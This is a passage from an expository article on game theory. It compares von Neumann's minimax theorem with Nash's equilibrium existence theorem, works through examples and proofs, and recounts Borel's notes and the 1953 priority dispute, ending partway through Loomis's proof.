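# Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem and Nash's Existence Theorem: Zero-Sum and Non-Zero-Sum Games Compared

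## Games, mixed strategies and the two orders of choosing

Von Neumann's minimax theorem and Nash's existence theorem are results in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on the choices of several people. The Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann published the first in 1928, and the American mathematician John Nash published the second in 1950. Both theorems concern games in which each player has finitely many ways to play, and both require that players be allowed to choose at random. Von Neumann's theorem covers two-player games in which one player gains exactly what the other loses, and it determines how much each can expect from the game. Nash's theorem covers any number of players with any mixture of common and opposed interests, but its conclusion is much weaker.

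### Players, strategies and payoffs

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of n players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function. A player's payoff function measures how good the result is for that player by assigning a number to every combination of pure strategies, one strategy per player.

A pure strategy is a complete plan, which the player chooses with certainty, for every situation that could arise in a game. In chess, it is a full set of instructions for answering anything the opponent might do, and a single move is only a small part of it. Holzman, in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, points out that two players could hand such instructions to a referee, who would work out the result without anybody having to play.

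This idea of a strategy allows a simple table to represent a long and complicated game. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces the steps in the 1928 paper. Von Neumann started with a series of events, some of which depend on chance and some on the decisions of players who may know only part of what has happened so far. Once every player has a complete plan, each makes just one choice, without knowing the others' choices. Von Neumann then removed chance events, such as dice rolls and card shuffles, by replacing the actual gains with expected values, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by probability. In the game that remains, each player picks one strategy from a list at the same time, and their choices determine the payoffs.

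Von Neumann also required the game to be zero-sum, meaning that the payoffs of all the players add up to zero at every outcome. When there are only two players, this makes their interests exactly opposite, and a table needs only one number in each box, because the second player's payoff is the first player's with the sign reversed. The interests of three or more players need not be opposite, since two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. Nash dropped the zero-sum requirement but assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others.

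Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each put down a coin, showing Head or Tail. If the coins match, the row player wins a dollar from the column player; if they differ, she loses a dollar to him. These are her payoffs:

| | Column shows Head | Column shows Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows Head | 1 | −1 |
| Row shows Tail | −1 | 1 |

### Choosing first and choosing second

In matching pennies, both players choose at once. We can measure what the row player can count on by imagining that one player goes first and shows the coin, and the other then replies.

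Suppose the order, from her point of view, is "I choose first and you reply". Whichever side she shows, the column player shows the other, and she loses a dollar. The best she can secure is −1. This is her maximin value: for each of her own strategies she finds the worst payoff that the opponent could inflict on her, and she then picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. Now suppose the order is "you choose first and I reply". She sees his coin, matches it and wins a dollar, and he has no way to prevent it. Her minimax value is therefore 1. To find it in general, take each strategy of the opponent, work out the payoff from her best reply to it, and pick the lowest of these numbers. If u(x, y) stands for her payoff when she plays x and the opponent plays y, the two definitions are

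maximin value = max_x min_y u(x, y)

minimax value = min_y max_x u(x, y)

Both formulas use only her payoffs and assume the opponent wants to hurt her as much as he can, whether or not he gains by it. This is accurate in a two-player zero-sum game, where her loss is his gain, but it may be absurd in other games. Holzman gives the example of two drivers approaching each other on a road, where each gets 1 if they both keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they collide. Neither driver has a reason to suppose that the other is trying to crash.

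The maximin value is never above the minimax value. To prove it, take any strategy x* of hers and any strategy y* of the opponent's. Then

min_y u(x*, y) ≤ u(x*, y*) ≤ max_x u(x, y*)

The left-hand side does not depend on y*, and the right-hand side does not depend on x*. So the largest left-hand side is at most the smallest right-hand side, which proves the inequality. This proof, which appears as a lemma in the textbook *Game Theory, Alive*, does not use the zero-sum condition. Intuitively, a player who goes second can ignore what she has seen and play whatever she would have played first, so the extra information cannot make her worse off.

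How far apart the two values lie depends on the game. In matching pennies the gap is 2, as wide as the payoffs permit. In some games there is no gap at all. The lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games* contain this example, again with the row player's payoffs:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The worst payoff in row T is 3 and the worst in row B is 1, so her maximin value is 3. The best payoffs in the three columns are 6, 3 and 5, so her minimax value is also 3. The entry at (T, M) is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, so (T, M) is a saddle point. Neither player is worse off choosing first, because T and M remain good choices even after the other player has seen them.

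Chess belongs in the same group if the rules limit the length of a game. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. With payoffs of 1, −1 and 0 for a win, a loss and a draw, this means that the maximin and minimax values are equal in pure strategies. Nobody knows which of the three cases is true. Chess differs from matching pennies because chess players see every move before they answer it, whereas a player in matching pennies can hope to win only because the opponent does not know their choice.

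### Choosing at random

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own pure strategies. The player privately draws a pure strategy from this distribution and plays it. Different players' draws are independent. A pure strategy is the special case in which a single strategy has probability 1.

Suppose the row player shows Head with probability p and the column player shows Head with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Her expected payoff is the first probability minus the second, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

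In mixed strategies, it no longer matters who goes first. If the row player goes first, she reveals p, but the column player has to reply before the lottery takes place. He shows Tail if p is above one half and Head if it is below, so her expected payoff is −|2p − 1|. The highest she can make this is 0, at p = 1/2. If he goes first and reveals q, her best reply earns her |2q − 1|, and the lowest he can make this is 0, at q = 1/2. The maximin and minimax values, which were −1 and 1 in pure strategies, are therefore both 0.

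Only the player who chooses first needs to randomise. The second player knows the first player's mixed strategy, and the payoff from any mixture of replies is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure replies, so no mixture can do better than the best pure reply. For the same reason, testing a mixed strategy against the opponent's pure strategies is enough to find the payoff it guarantees.

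Holzman works through a game that lacks the symmetry of matching pennies and gets the same result. The row player's payoffs are 8 and 3 in the first row and 1 and 5 in the second. In pure strategies her maximin value is 3 and her minimax value is 5. If she tosses a fair coin to choose her row, she gets 4.5 on average against the first column and 4 against the second, which raises her guarantee from 3 to 4. If she instead plays the first row with probability 4/9 and the second with probability 5/9, she averages 37/9, about 4.11, against either column. The column player can hold her to 37/9 whichever row she picks by playing the first column with probability 2/9 and the second with probability 7/9. Randomising has therefore raised the maximin value and lowered the minimax value until they are equal. Holzman thinks that the French mathematician Émile Borel was probably the first to notice this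 effect, and von Neumann proved that it occurs in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

When a player has several opponents, the definition of the minimax value must specify whether the opponents can coordinate their random choices. If they cannot, the player's maximin and minimax values may differ even in mixed strategies.

In the lopsided game the row player gets 8, 3, 1 or 5, and the guarantee of 37/9 applies only to her average payoff. Judging a mixed strategy by its expected payoff therefore assumes something about what players want, and Osborne (2004) explains how much it assumes in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. In matching pennies it assumes very little. There are only two outcomes, so anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning will rank lotteries in the same order as their expected payoffs. With three outcomes, a player's ranking of the outcomes no longer determines how she ranks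 lotteries over them. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c may prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c, or may prefer the reverse.

Game theorists deal with this by choosing the payoff numbers so that a player prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected payoff is higher. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made the first systematic study of such preferences in 1944. These numbers reflect the player's attitude to risk. Payoffs of 10, 9 and 0 for a, b and c describe a cautious player, who prefers b for certain to a lottery between a and c unless the chance of a is at least 9/10. Payoffs of 10, 1 and 0 describe a gambler, who prefers the lottery whenever the chance of a is above 1/10. A payoff is therefore not generally a sum of money, though the two can coincide for a player who is indifferent to risk.

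People do not always have preferences of this kind. In a well-known example that Osborne describes, many people prefer 2 million dollars for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of 10 million, an 89% chance of 2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Offered either an 11% chance of 2 million or a 10% chance of 10 million, many take the 10% chance of 10 million. No payoff function u fits both answers, because the first requires 0.11u(2) to be greater than 0.1u(10) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. The choices were hypothetical, and experiments with smaller, real stakes show few such inconsistencies. Osborne finds the evidence at least suggestive but keeps the assumption, as most game theorists do. The assumption affects where the two theorems apply, because mathematically they are statements about expected payoffs. Nash (1950) notes in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*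 that when the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities.

Some authors write sup and inf where the formulas above have max and min. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that none of them falls below. A supremum differs from a maximum when a player can approach a number without reaching it. For example, a player who may name any number below 1 and receive that amount has a supremum of 1 but no best choice. This cannot happen in a finite game. Pure strategies give only finitely many payoffs to compare. In mixed strategies, the probabilities range over a closed and bounded set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included, and the expected payoff varies continuously with them. A continuous function on such a set always reaches its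 largest and smallest values. The worst-case payoff min_y u(x, y) is also a continuous function of x, as *Game Theory, Alive* shows, so the outer maximum exists too. The same holds with the roles reversed.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is a strategy that maximises their expected payoff when the other players' strategies are fixed. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, assigns each player a mixed strategy that is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

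Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four outcomes the player who lost a dollar would have won one by showing the other side. It has exactly one equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which both players show Head with probability 1/2. If the column player does this, the row player wins half the time whatever she does, so all of her strategies are best responses, including the even mixture. The same holds for him. Osborne also shows why no other pair of strategies is an equilibrium. If the column player showed Head less than half the time, her only best response would be to show Tail for certain. His only best response to that would be to show Head for certain, which contradicts the assumption that he shows it less than half the time. The equilibrium does not require anyone to toss a coin, because a player who meets a random opponent from a large population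 in which half the people always show Head and half always show Tail faces the same odds.

At this equilibrium, neither player gains by choosing the even mixture over any other strategy, since all strategies do equally well against the opponent's even mixture. The mixture does, however, protect its user against an opponent who plays differently. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is always a best response and always secures the maximin value. Outside that class, as Holzman observes, the definition of equilibrium requires only a best response.

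The two drivers' game has three equilibria, in which both keep right, both keep left, or each tosses a coin to choose a side. The first two give each driver a payoff of 1, and the third gives each only 1/2. If one driver follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they crash. Nash called equilibria interchangeable when combining players' strategies from different equilibria always produces an equilibrium. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are always interchangeable, and *Strictly Competitive Games* includes a proof that they all yield the same payoffs.

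Von Neumann's theorem applies to finite two-player games whose payoffs add up to zero. In mixed strategies, the row player's maximin and minimax values are then the same number v, the value of the game. She has an optimal strategy that brings her at least v on average whatever the column player does, he has one that limits his average loss to at most v whatever she does, and any optimal strategy of hers forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of his. Nash's theorem states that every finite game, with any number of players and any payoffs, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. It does not provide a value, a guarantee against opponents who depart from the equilibrium, or any assurance that strategies taken from different equilibria form an equilibrium together.

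## 1921–1928: Borel's question and von Neumann's minimax theorem

Borel published a series of notes on games between 1921 and 1927, and von Neumann's theorem answers the question that recurs in them. Earlier mathematicians had analysed single games, including James Waldegrave on the card game le Her, Joseph Bertrand on baccarat in 1899, and Ernst Zermelo on chess in 1913. According to Kjeldsen, Borel was the first to try to build a general theory.

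### Borel's notes

Borel's 1921 note is about symmetric games in which two players, A and B, choose from the same list of complete plans C₁, …, Cₙ. If A chooses Cᵢ and B chooses Cₖ, then A wins with probability 1/2 + αᵢₖ. We can call αᵢₖ the margin of Cᵢ over Cₖ. It lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and αₖᵢ = −αᵢₖ. Borel let the players choose their plans at random and asked whether A could pick probabilities that would give him an even chance of winning whatever B did.

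If some plan does at least as well as each of the others, A can play it. The harder case with three plans resembles rock-paper-scissors. Suppose C₁ beats C₂ by a margin of 0.1, C₂ beats C₃ by 0.2, and C₃ beats C₁ by 0.3. A should play each plan with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 1/3 for C₁, 1/2 for C₂ and 1/6 for C₃. If B plays C₁, A loses 0.1 half the time and gains 0.3 a sixth of the time, and the two cancel. The same happens against C₂ and C₃.

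Borel solved the case of three plans in 1921 but was convinced that with more plans the answer would generally be no. By 1923 he had solved the case of five, and he thought that seven would probably work too, but he still expected the answer to be no for larger numbers. The margins form a square table in which the entry in row i and column k is minus the entry in row k and column i. Borel calculated only with odd numbers of plans because the determinant of such a table is then zero, so there are weights, not all zero, that make the average margin against every plan exactly zero. But some of these weights may be negative, in which case they can't be used as probabilities.

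In a 1924 book on probability, Borel let αᵢₖ stand for the money B pays A, and asked whether A could avoid losing on average. He still thought this would be impossible with more than seven plans. By 1926 he had found no argument for this belief, and he set out both possibilities and left the question open. Some historians see his putting the positive answer first as a sign that he had begun to change his mind.

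Borel asked only about symmetric games, but a positive answer for all of them would imply that the maximin and minimax values are equal in every two-player zero-sum game. Let g(i, j) be the row player's payoff in any such game, and let a fair coin toss decide who plays the rows. Each player must now prepare a plan (i, j), with a row i and a column j. The average payoff of (i, j) against (i′, j′) is ½[g(i, j′) − g(i′, j)], and this new game is symmetric. Suppose some random choice of plan never loses on average, and let x and y be the probabilities it gives to the rows and columns. Then x gives the row player at least as high an average payoff against any column as any row gives her against y. Her maximin value is therefore at least as high as her minimax value, and since it can never be higher, the two are equal. A game with three rows and three columns becomes a symmetric game with nine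 plans, a size at which Borel expected the answer to be no.

### From a game to a single choice

Von Neumann presented his theorem to the mathematics seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and submitted it to *Mathematische Annalen* in July 1927. The journal published it in 1928 as *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"). Von Neumann opens the paper by asking how one of n players in a game should play to get the best result. He counted roulette, chess, baccarat and bridge as games, and said that any event could be treated as one if we consider its effects on its participants.

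Once every player has a complete plan, all of these games take the same form, in which each player makes a single choice. The timing of chance events, such as dice rolls, then makes no difference, so von Neumann merged them into a single draw before averaging the gains.

Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, gives an example that shows how this works in a game with several moves. Player I picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, and player II tries to guess it. After each wrong guess, I says whether the guess was too high or too low. When II finds the card, he pays I one unit for every guess he made. Player I has three pure strategies, one for each card. Leaving out obviously bad plans, II has five:

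- (a) guess 1, then 2, then 3;
- (b) guess 1, then 3, then 2;
- (c) guess 2, then whichever card the answer points to;
- (d) guess 3, then 1, then 2;
- (e) guess 3, then 2, then 1.

He stops as soon as he is right. The payments to I are:

| | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Card 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Card 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The game, which could last up to three rounds, is now a table in which each player chooses once. With pure strategies, Player I can guarantee herself only 1, and Player II can be sure of paying no more than 2 by choosing (c). If Player I picks the cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, she gets an average of 9/5 against each of (b), (c) and (d), and 2 against (a) and (e). If Player II chooses (b), (c) and (d) with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, he pays an average of 9/5 whichever card she picked. The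 value of the game is therefore 9/5.

Von Neumann used mixed strategies to close gaps like the one between 1 and 2. He imagined each player numbering their strategies and drawing a number from an urn that contains the numbers in proportions the player has chosen.

### The theorem and condition (K)

Suppose the first player has ℓ₁ pure strategies and plays them with probabilities ξ = (ξ₁, ξ₂, …), and the second has ℓ₂ and plays them with probabilities η = (η₁, η₂, …). The first player's expected payoff is

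h(ξ, η) = Σₚ Σ_q g(p, q) ξₚ η_q

where p runs from 1 to ℓ₁ and q from 1 to ℓ₂. This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in ξ when η is fixed and linear in η when ξ is fixed. Von Neumann's theorem states that

max_ξ min_η h(ξ, η) = min_η max_ξ h(ξ, η)

and that some pair of mixed strategies ξ⁰, η⁰ gives exactly this payoff.

In the game where the row player's payoffs are 3 and −1 in the first row and −2 and 1 in the second, her maximin value in pure strategies is −1 and her minimax value is 1. If she plays the first row with probability p, her expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against the first column and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the second. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 3/7, and both are then 1/7. If the column player plays the first column with probability q, the row player's expected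 payoff is 4q − 1 from the first row and 1 − 3q from the second. These are equal at q = 2/7, where both are again 1/7, so the value of the game is 1/7.

We can see the saddle point directly by rearranging the expected payoff:

h = 7(p − 3/7)(q − 2/7) + 1/7

When p = 3/7, the product is zero and q has no effect. When q = 2/7, p has no effect.

Von Neumann proved more than he needed for games. He considered any continuous function f(ξ, η), where the components of ξ are non-negative and add up to at most 1, and the same holds for η. The sums may be below 1 because a player with ℓ₁ strategies needs to specify only ℓ₁ − 1 probabilities, and the last one is whatever remains. In place of bilinearity he assumed a weaker property, which he labelled (K):

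- if f(ξ′, η) ≥ A and f(ξ″, η) ≥ A, then f(ξ, η) ≥ A for every ξ on the straight line between ξ′ and ξ″;
- if f(ξ, η′) ≤ A and f(ξ, η″) ≤ A, then f(ξ, η) ≤ A for every η on the straight line between η′ and η″.

Mathematicians now call such a function quasi-concave in ξ and quasi-convex in η. Nikaidô's *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* (1954) states the theorem in these terms. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and f is quasi-concave in ξ if, for every fixed η and every number A, the points ξ at which f is at least A form a convex set. An expected payoff in a two-player game always satisfies (K), because the payoff from a mixture of ξ′ and ξ″ is a weighted average of their payoffs and cannot fall below the lower of them. The second half of (K) can fail when a player faces two opponents who randomise independently.

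The theorem is false without some condition of this kind. Let f(ξ, η) = (ξ − η)², where the maximizing player picks ξ and the minimizing player picks η, both between 0 and 1. If the maximizing player goes first, the minimizing player copies her number and the result is 0. If the minimizing player goes first, his best choice is 1/2, and the maximizing player answers with 0 or 1 and gets 1/4. When η = 1/2, f is at least 1/4 at ξ = 0 and ξ = 1 but not between them, which violates (K).

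### The proof

The plan of von Neumann's 1928 proof is simple. He treated one variable at a time, so he needed to find saddle points only for functions of two numbers. The proof still has a reputation for difficulty. His biographer Steve Heims called it "a tour de force", and Kjeldsen remarks that most histories describe it as hard and add little else.

A maximum over ξ is the same as a maximum over ξ₁, then over the values of ξ₂ that ξ₁ allows, and so on. The left-hand side of the theorem is therefore a string of maxima over single components followed by a string of minima over single components, and the right-hand side has the same operations with the minima first. Repeatedly swapping a maximum with the minimum next to it turns one side into the other, which takes M × N swaps if ξ has M components and η has N. Von Neumann had to prove that each swap leaves the result unchanged, and that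 the argument still applies to the function left after each operation.

(K) helps meet this second requirement. Let F be the function that remains after maximising f over the last component of ξ. If F is at least A at two points ξ′ and ξ″, we can choose a last component for each that makes f at least A. By (K), f is at least A all along the line between these two extended points, so F is at least A all along the line between ξ′ and ξ″. For the other half of the condition, suppose that F is at most A at η′ and η″. Then f is at most A at both, whatever the last component of ξ, so by (K) it is at most A between them, and so is F. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, works for minimising over a component of η. Both operations also preserve continuity. Von Neumann could therefore carry them out in any order without losing (K).

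To justify a single swap, fix every variable except one component of ξ and one of η, and write ξ and η for these two numbers. They range over the intervals from 0 to a and from 0 to b, so f is a function on a rectangle. It is enough to find a saddle point (ξ₀, η₀) there. The maximising player guarantees herself at least f(ξ₀, η₀) by choosing ξ₀, and the minimising player holds her to at most that number by choosing η₀. The maximin value is then at least f(ξ₀, η₀) and the minimax value is at most f(ξ₀, η₀), so both equal it.

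For each ξ, the minimising player's best replies are the values of η that make f(ξ, η) as small as possible. By (K), if two values of η reach this minimum, so does every value between them. Since f is continuous, the best replies therefore form a closed interval. The maximising player's best replies to each η form a closed interval for the same reasons. Continuity also implies that if a sequence of choices converges, and the best replies to them converge, then the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the choices. Von Neumann expressed this by saying that the lower ends of the intervals vary lower semi-continuously and the upper ends upper semi-continuously.

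Suppose the maximising player starts at some ξ, the minimising player answers with any of his best replies, and she answers that with any of hers. Let D(ξ) be the set of all the points she can reach. If ξ belongs to D(ξ), then ξ and some η are best replies to each other, so the pair is a saddle point. Von Neumann proved in two steps that such a ξ exists.

First, D(ξ) is a closed interval. By semi-continuity, it has a smallest and a largest member. Suppose that some number t between them were missing. For each η among the minimising player's best replies to ξ, the interval of best replies to η would then lie wholly to the left or wholly to the right of t, and both cases would occur. These η's fill an interval, so some point η′ in that interval would have η's of both kinds at it or arbitrarily close to it. In the limit, the interval of best replies to η′ would have to reach t from both sides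 and so contain t, which is a contradiction.

The second step uses the same reasoning to show that some ξ belongs to its own D(ξ). Suppose that none did. Then D(0) would lie to the right of 0, and D(a) to the left of a. Some point between 0 and a would have, arbitrarily close to it, both ξ's whose intervals lie to their right and ξ's whose intervals lie to their left. In the limit, the interval at that point would contain the point itself. This contradicts the assumption and completes the proof.

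In the game with value 1/7, each player has only one free probability, so a single swap is enough. If p is below 3/7, the column player's best reply is q = 1, and the row player's best reply to that is p = 1. If p is above 3/7, the column player's best reply is q = 0, and the row player's is then p = 0. At p = 3/7, every q is a best reply, and the row player's best replies to them together cover the interval from 0 to 1. So 3/7 is the only p that belongs to its own set D(p), and the q that leads back to it is 2/7. With f = (ξ − η)², the argument fails at the first step. The best reply to ξ = 1/2 is η = 1/2, and the best replies to that are only 0 and 1, so D(1/2) has a gap around 1/2, where the saddle point ought to be.

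### Optimal strategies

Let v be the value of the game. Von Neumann defined A as the set of mixed strategies ξ that guarantee the first player an expected payoff of at least v, and B as the set of the second player's mixed strategies η that limit that payoff to at most v. If ξ is in A and η is in B, the first player's expected payoff h(ξ, η) is therefore exactly v.

This is why optimal strategies are interchangeable. If ξ is in A and η is in B, the first player cannot get more than v against η, and the second cannot hold her below v when she plays ξ, so neither can gain by switching and the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, at any equilibrium her payoff is the most she can get against η, which is at least the minimax value, and also the least he can hold her to when she plays ξ, which is at most the maximin value. Since both values are v, her payoff is v, and ξ and η are optimal. The equilibria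 are therefore exactly the pairs with one member from A and one from B, so two players who choose their optimal strategies independently will still be in equilibrium.

A and B are both convex. A mixed strategy belongs to A if it earns at least v against every column, and if two strategies do this, so does any weighted average of them. The same holds for B. Suppose that in matching pennies the column player may also pass, which gives both players 0. The row player must still show Head and Tail with equal probability. The column player can pass, show Head and Tail with equal probability, or mix these two strategies, so his optimal strategies form a line segment with those two as end points. In general, as Raghavan explains, the set of optimal strategies is closed and bounded and has finitely many corners, and every other optimal strategy is a weighted average of the corners.

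In a symmetric game the value is 0 and both players have the same optimal strategies. If one player could guarantee more than 0, the other could too, by using the same strategy, and they cannot both win on average. Von Neumann's theorem therefore shows that the answer to Borel's question is yes for any number of plans.

An optimal strategy protects a player but does not necessarily take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In the game with value 1/7, suppose the column player chooses his two columns equally often. The row player could earn 1 by always playing the first row, but her optimal mixture still earns 1/7. Some critics have therefore called the solution too defensive.

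The historian Luca Dell'Aglio connects this with Borel's doubts. Borel wrote several times about the advantage of being the better psychologist, who observes and analyses the opponent more closely, an advantage that disappears against an optimal strategy. Dell'Aglio concludes that Borel and von Neumann were working on different problems. Kjeldsen disagrees, and Borel's calculations support her. With three and five plans, he was looking for a mixture that would be safe even if the opponent found out about it, as von Neumann was. Kjeldsen thinks the two differed in approach. Borel asked whether one player could be safe, whereas von Neumann considered both players' mixtures together, compared the maximin with the minimax, and so came to see the solution as a saddle point.

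### What von Neumann knew in 1928, and the dispute of 1953

Later mathematicians found simpler proofs by connecting the theorem with other parts of mathematics, and some historians have read these connections back into the original. One such connection is with fixed points. A fixed point of a function is a point that the function maps to itself, and Brouwer's theorem, from topology, guarantees one for any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself. The sets D(ξ) fit this pattern if a function may send each point to an interval, since the ξ that von Neumann found lies in the interval assigned to it. Kuhn and Tucker (1958) accordingly wrote, in *John von Neumann's Work in the Theory of Games and Mathematical Economics*, that von Neumann had based the 1928 proof explicitly on extensions of Brouwer's theorem.

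Kjeldsen finds no mention of fixed points in the 1928 paper. Her stronger evidence is von Neumann's 1937 paper on an expanding economy, which does use a generalised fixed-point theorem. He announced the generalisation in the title and said that it solved the problem from the theory of games "in a new way". He would hardly have written this if he had already thought of the 1928 proof as a fixed-point argument. Kuhn and Tucker were right that one can extract a fixed-point theorem from the proof, but "explicitly" overstates the connection.

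She reaches the same conclusion about linear inequalities. We can find an optimal ξ and η by solving a system of them, one for each row and each column. The payoff from ξ must be at least v against every column, and the payoff against η must be at most v for every row. Von Neumann came close to this in his remarks on A and B, but he did not write down such a system in 1928, and his proof also covers functions that are not linear. In 1937 he still called the link between games and his system of inequalities odd. Borel's student Jean Ville gave the first proof based on inequalities in 1938.

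These details became important in 1953, when the January issue of *Econometrica* carried English translations of three of Borel's notes. Few people had known of the notes, and most accounts of the theory began with von Neumann's paper. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who had arranged the translations, introduced Borel as the "initiator" of the theory. In his commentary, Fréchet argued that Borel had been the first to see that it mattered whether the theorem held for any number of strategies, and that he had proved it for three and five. He wrote that a full proof would have added nothing to Borel's originality, because Hermann Minkowski, Gyula Farkas and others had already published theorems on linear inequalities from which the minimax theorem follows easily. In his view, von Neumann had therefore "simply entered an open door".

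Leonard Savage, who translated the notes, recalled that von Neumann was very angry. In his published reply, von Neumann acknowledged that Borel had been the first to introduce pure and mixed strategies, but said that Borel had not proved the minimax theorem or even guessed that it was true, and that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem". He also wrote that the theorem's relation to convex sets was far from obvious between 1921 and 1938, and that it is a common fallacy to think that later steps in mathematics were obvious beforehand.

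Von Neumann also maintained that he had worked independently, and said in a footnote to the 1928 paper that he had learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs. Kjeldsen finds this convincing because of the dates. Von Neumann presented the theorem in Göttingen in 1926 but sent a short announcement to the Academy of Sciences in Paris only in May 1928, shortly before the full paper appeared. He would have had no reason to wait if he had known of Borel's work all along, but would have hurried to establish priority on discovering a rival. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* includes a translation of the announcement, which Borel communicated to the Academy. It is less clear why Borel did not mention the theorem in a chapter on games that he published in 1938, although Ville's proof of it appeared in the same volume. The historian Robert Leonard thinks he left it out deliberately.

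The record partly supports each side's claims about credit. Banks, reviewing *Toward a History of Game Theory*, a collection of historical essays, describes von Neumann's proof as the first, but says it followed closely on Borel's results for three and five strategies. Borel had used mixed strategies and posed the right question seven years before von Neumann's paper appeared. For most of that time he expected the minimax theorem to be false, though by 1926 he no longer ruled it out, so von Neumann's remark that Borel had failed even to surmise it is only a little unfair.

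Fréchet's claim about the open door is weaker, because it assumes that a theorem is equally important in every context. Kjeldsen compares the case with Kuhn and Tucker's 1950 optimisation theorem, which launched the field of nonlinear programming. William Karush had proved a similar result eleven years earlier in a master's thesis on the calculus of variations, where it seemed so unremarkable that he did not publish it. Similarly, the theorems of Minkowski and Farkas had been available for decades without leading anyone to a theory of games.

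## 1937–1947: linear inequalities, and games of more than two players

Between 1937 and 1947 von Neumann and others found two new ways to prove the minimax theorem, one based on linear inequalities and the other on fixed points. In the same years von Neumann and Morgenstern used the theorem to build a theory of games with more than two players.

### Ville's lemma and the theorem of the alternative

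Ville's 1938 proof relies on a lemma that Kjeldsen sets out. Suppose that, for every non-negative x = (x₁, …, xₙ), at least one of the linear expressions f₁(x), …, f_p(x) is non-negative. Then there are non-negative weights X₁, …, X_p, adding up to 1, such that X₁f₁(x) + … + X_pf_p(x) is non-negative for every non-negative x.

To apply this to games, let x be the column player's mixed strategy and fᵢ(x) the row player's expected payoff from row i. If the row player can get at least 0 by replying to each of the column player's mixed strategies, then she has a single mixed strategy that gets at least 0 against all of them.

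Morgenstern found Ville's article by chance while browsing in the library of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On Christmas Eve 1941 he noted in his diary that von Neumann had not known of it and was now discovering simpler and simpler proofs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern printed one of these in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It depends on what they called the theorem of the alternative for matrices, which *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* describes as essentially a reformulation of Ville's result. Applied to a game, it means that for every number c exactly one of these statements is true:

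- the row player has a mixed strategy that earns more than c on average against every column;
- the column player has a mixed strategy that holds her average payoff to c or less, whichever row she plays.

They cannot both be true, because the two strategies played against each other would give a payoff both above c and not above c. To see why one of them must be true, treat each column as a point whose coordinates are the row player's payoffs from her rows. When the column player mixes his columns, her expected payoffs are the coordinates of a weighted average of these points. These averages form a convex set H. Let Q be the set of points whose coordinates are all at most c, which is also convex.

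If H and Q have a point in common, the column player can limit the row player to at most c by playing the mixture that produces it. If they have none, we can separate them, because H is closed and bounded and Q is closed. That is, there are weights w₁, …, w_m and a number d such that the weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + w_mz_m is above d at every point z of H and below d at every point of Q. No weight can be negative, because Q contains points whose i-th coordinate is as far below zero as we like, and a negative wᵢ would make the weighted sum there as large as we like. The weights cannot all be zero, so we can divide them by their total and use them as probabilities. The weighted sum at (c, …, c), which belongs to Q, is then c, so it is above c at every column, since the columns belong to H. By playing her rows with these probabilities, the row player therefore earns more than c against every column.

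The maximin and minimax values must therefore be equal. Suppose the maximin value were smaller, and let c be a number strictly between them. The row player cannot guarantee more than c, so the column player can hold her to c. But c is below the minimax value, which is the lowest payoff he can hold her to.

In the game with payoffs 3 and −1 in the first row and −2 and 1 in the second, the two columns are the points (3, −2) and (−1, 1), and H is the line segment between them. On this segment, 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 1. Q is a quarter-plane with its corner at (c, c), where 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 7c. If c is below 1/7, Q does not reach the segment, and the weights 3 and 4 separate the two sets. Dividing the weights by their sum gives 3/7 and 4/7, the row player's optimal strategy. When c rises to 1/7, the corner touches the segment at (1/7, 1/7), which the column player produces by choosing the first column with probability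 2/7.

The mathematician Lynn Loomis published a proof in 1946 that does not need separation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern cited it in the preface to their second edition, and von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, recommends it as the standard textbook proof. It works by induction on the size of the table. Let u be the maximin value and v the minimax value. Let the row player use a strategy that guarantees her at least u, and the column player a strategy that holds her to at most v. If her strategy earns exactly u in every column and his allows exactly v in every row, then her payoff when they play each other is both u and v, so the two are equal. Otherwise, either some row earns less than v against his strategy or some column gives her more than u. The two cases are symmetric, so suppose the first holds.

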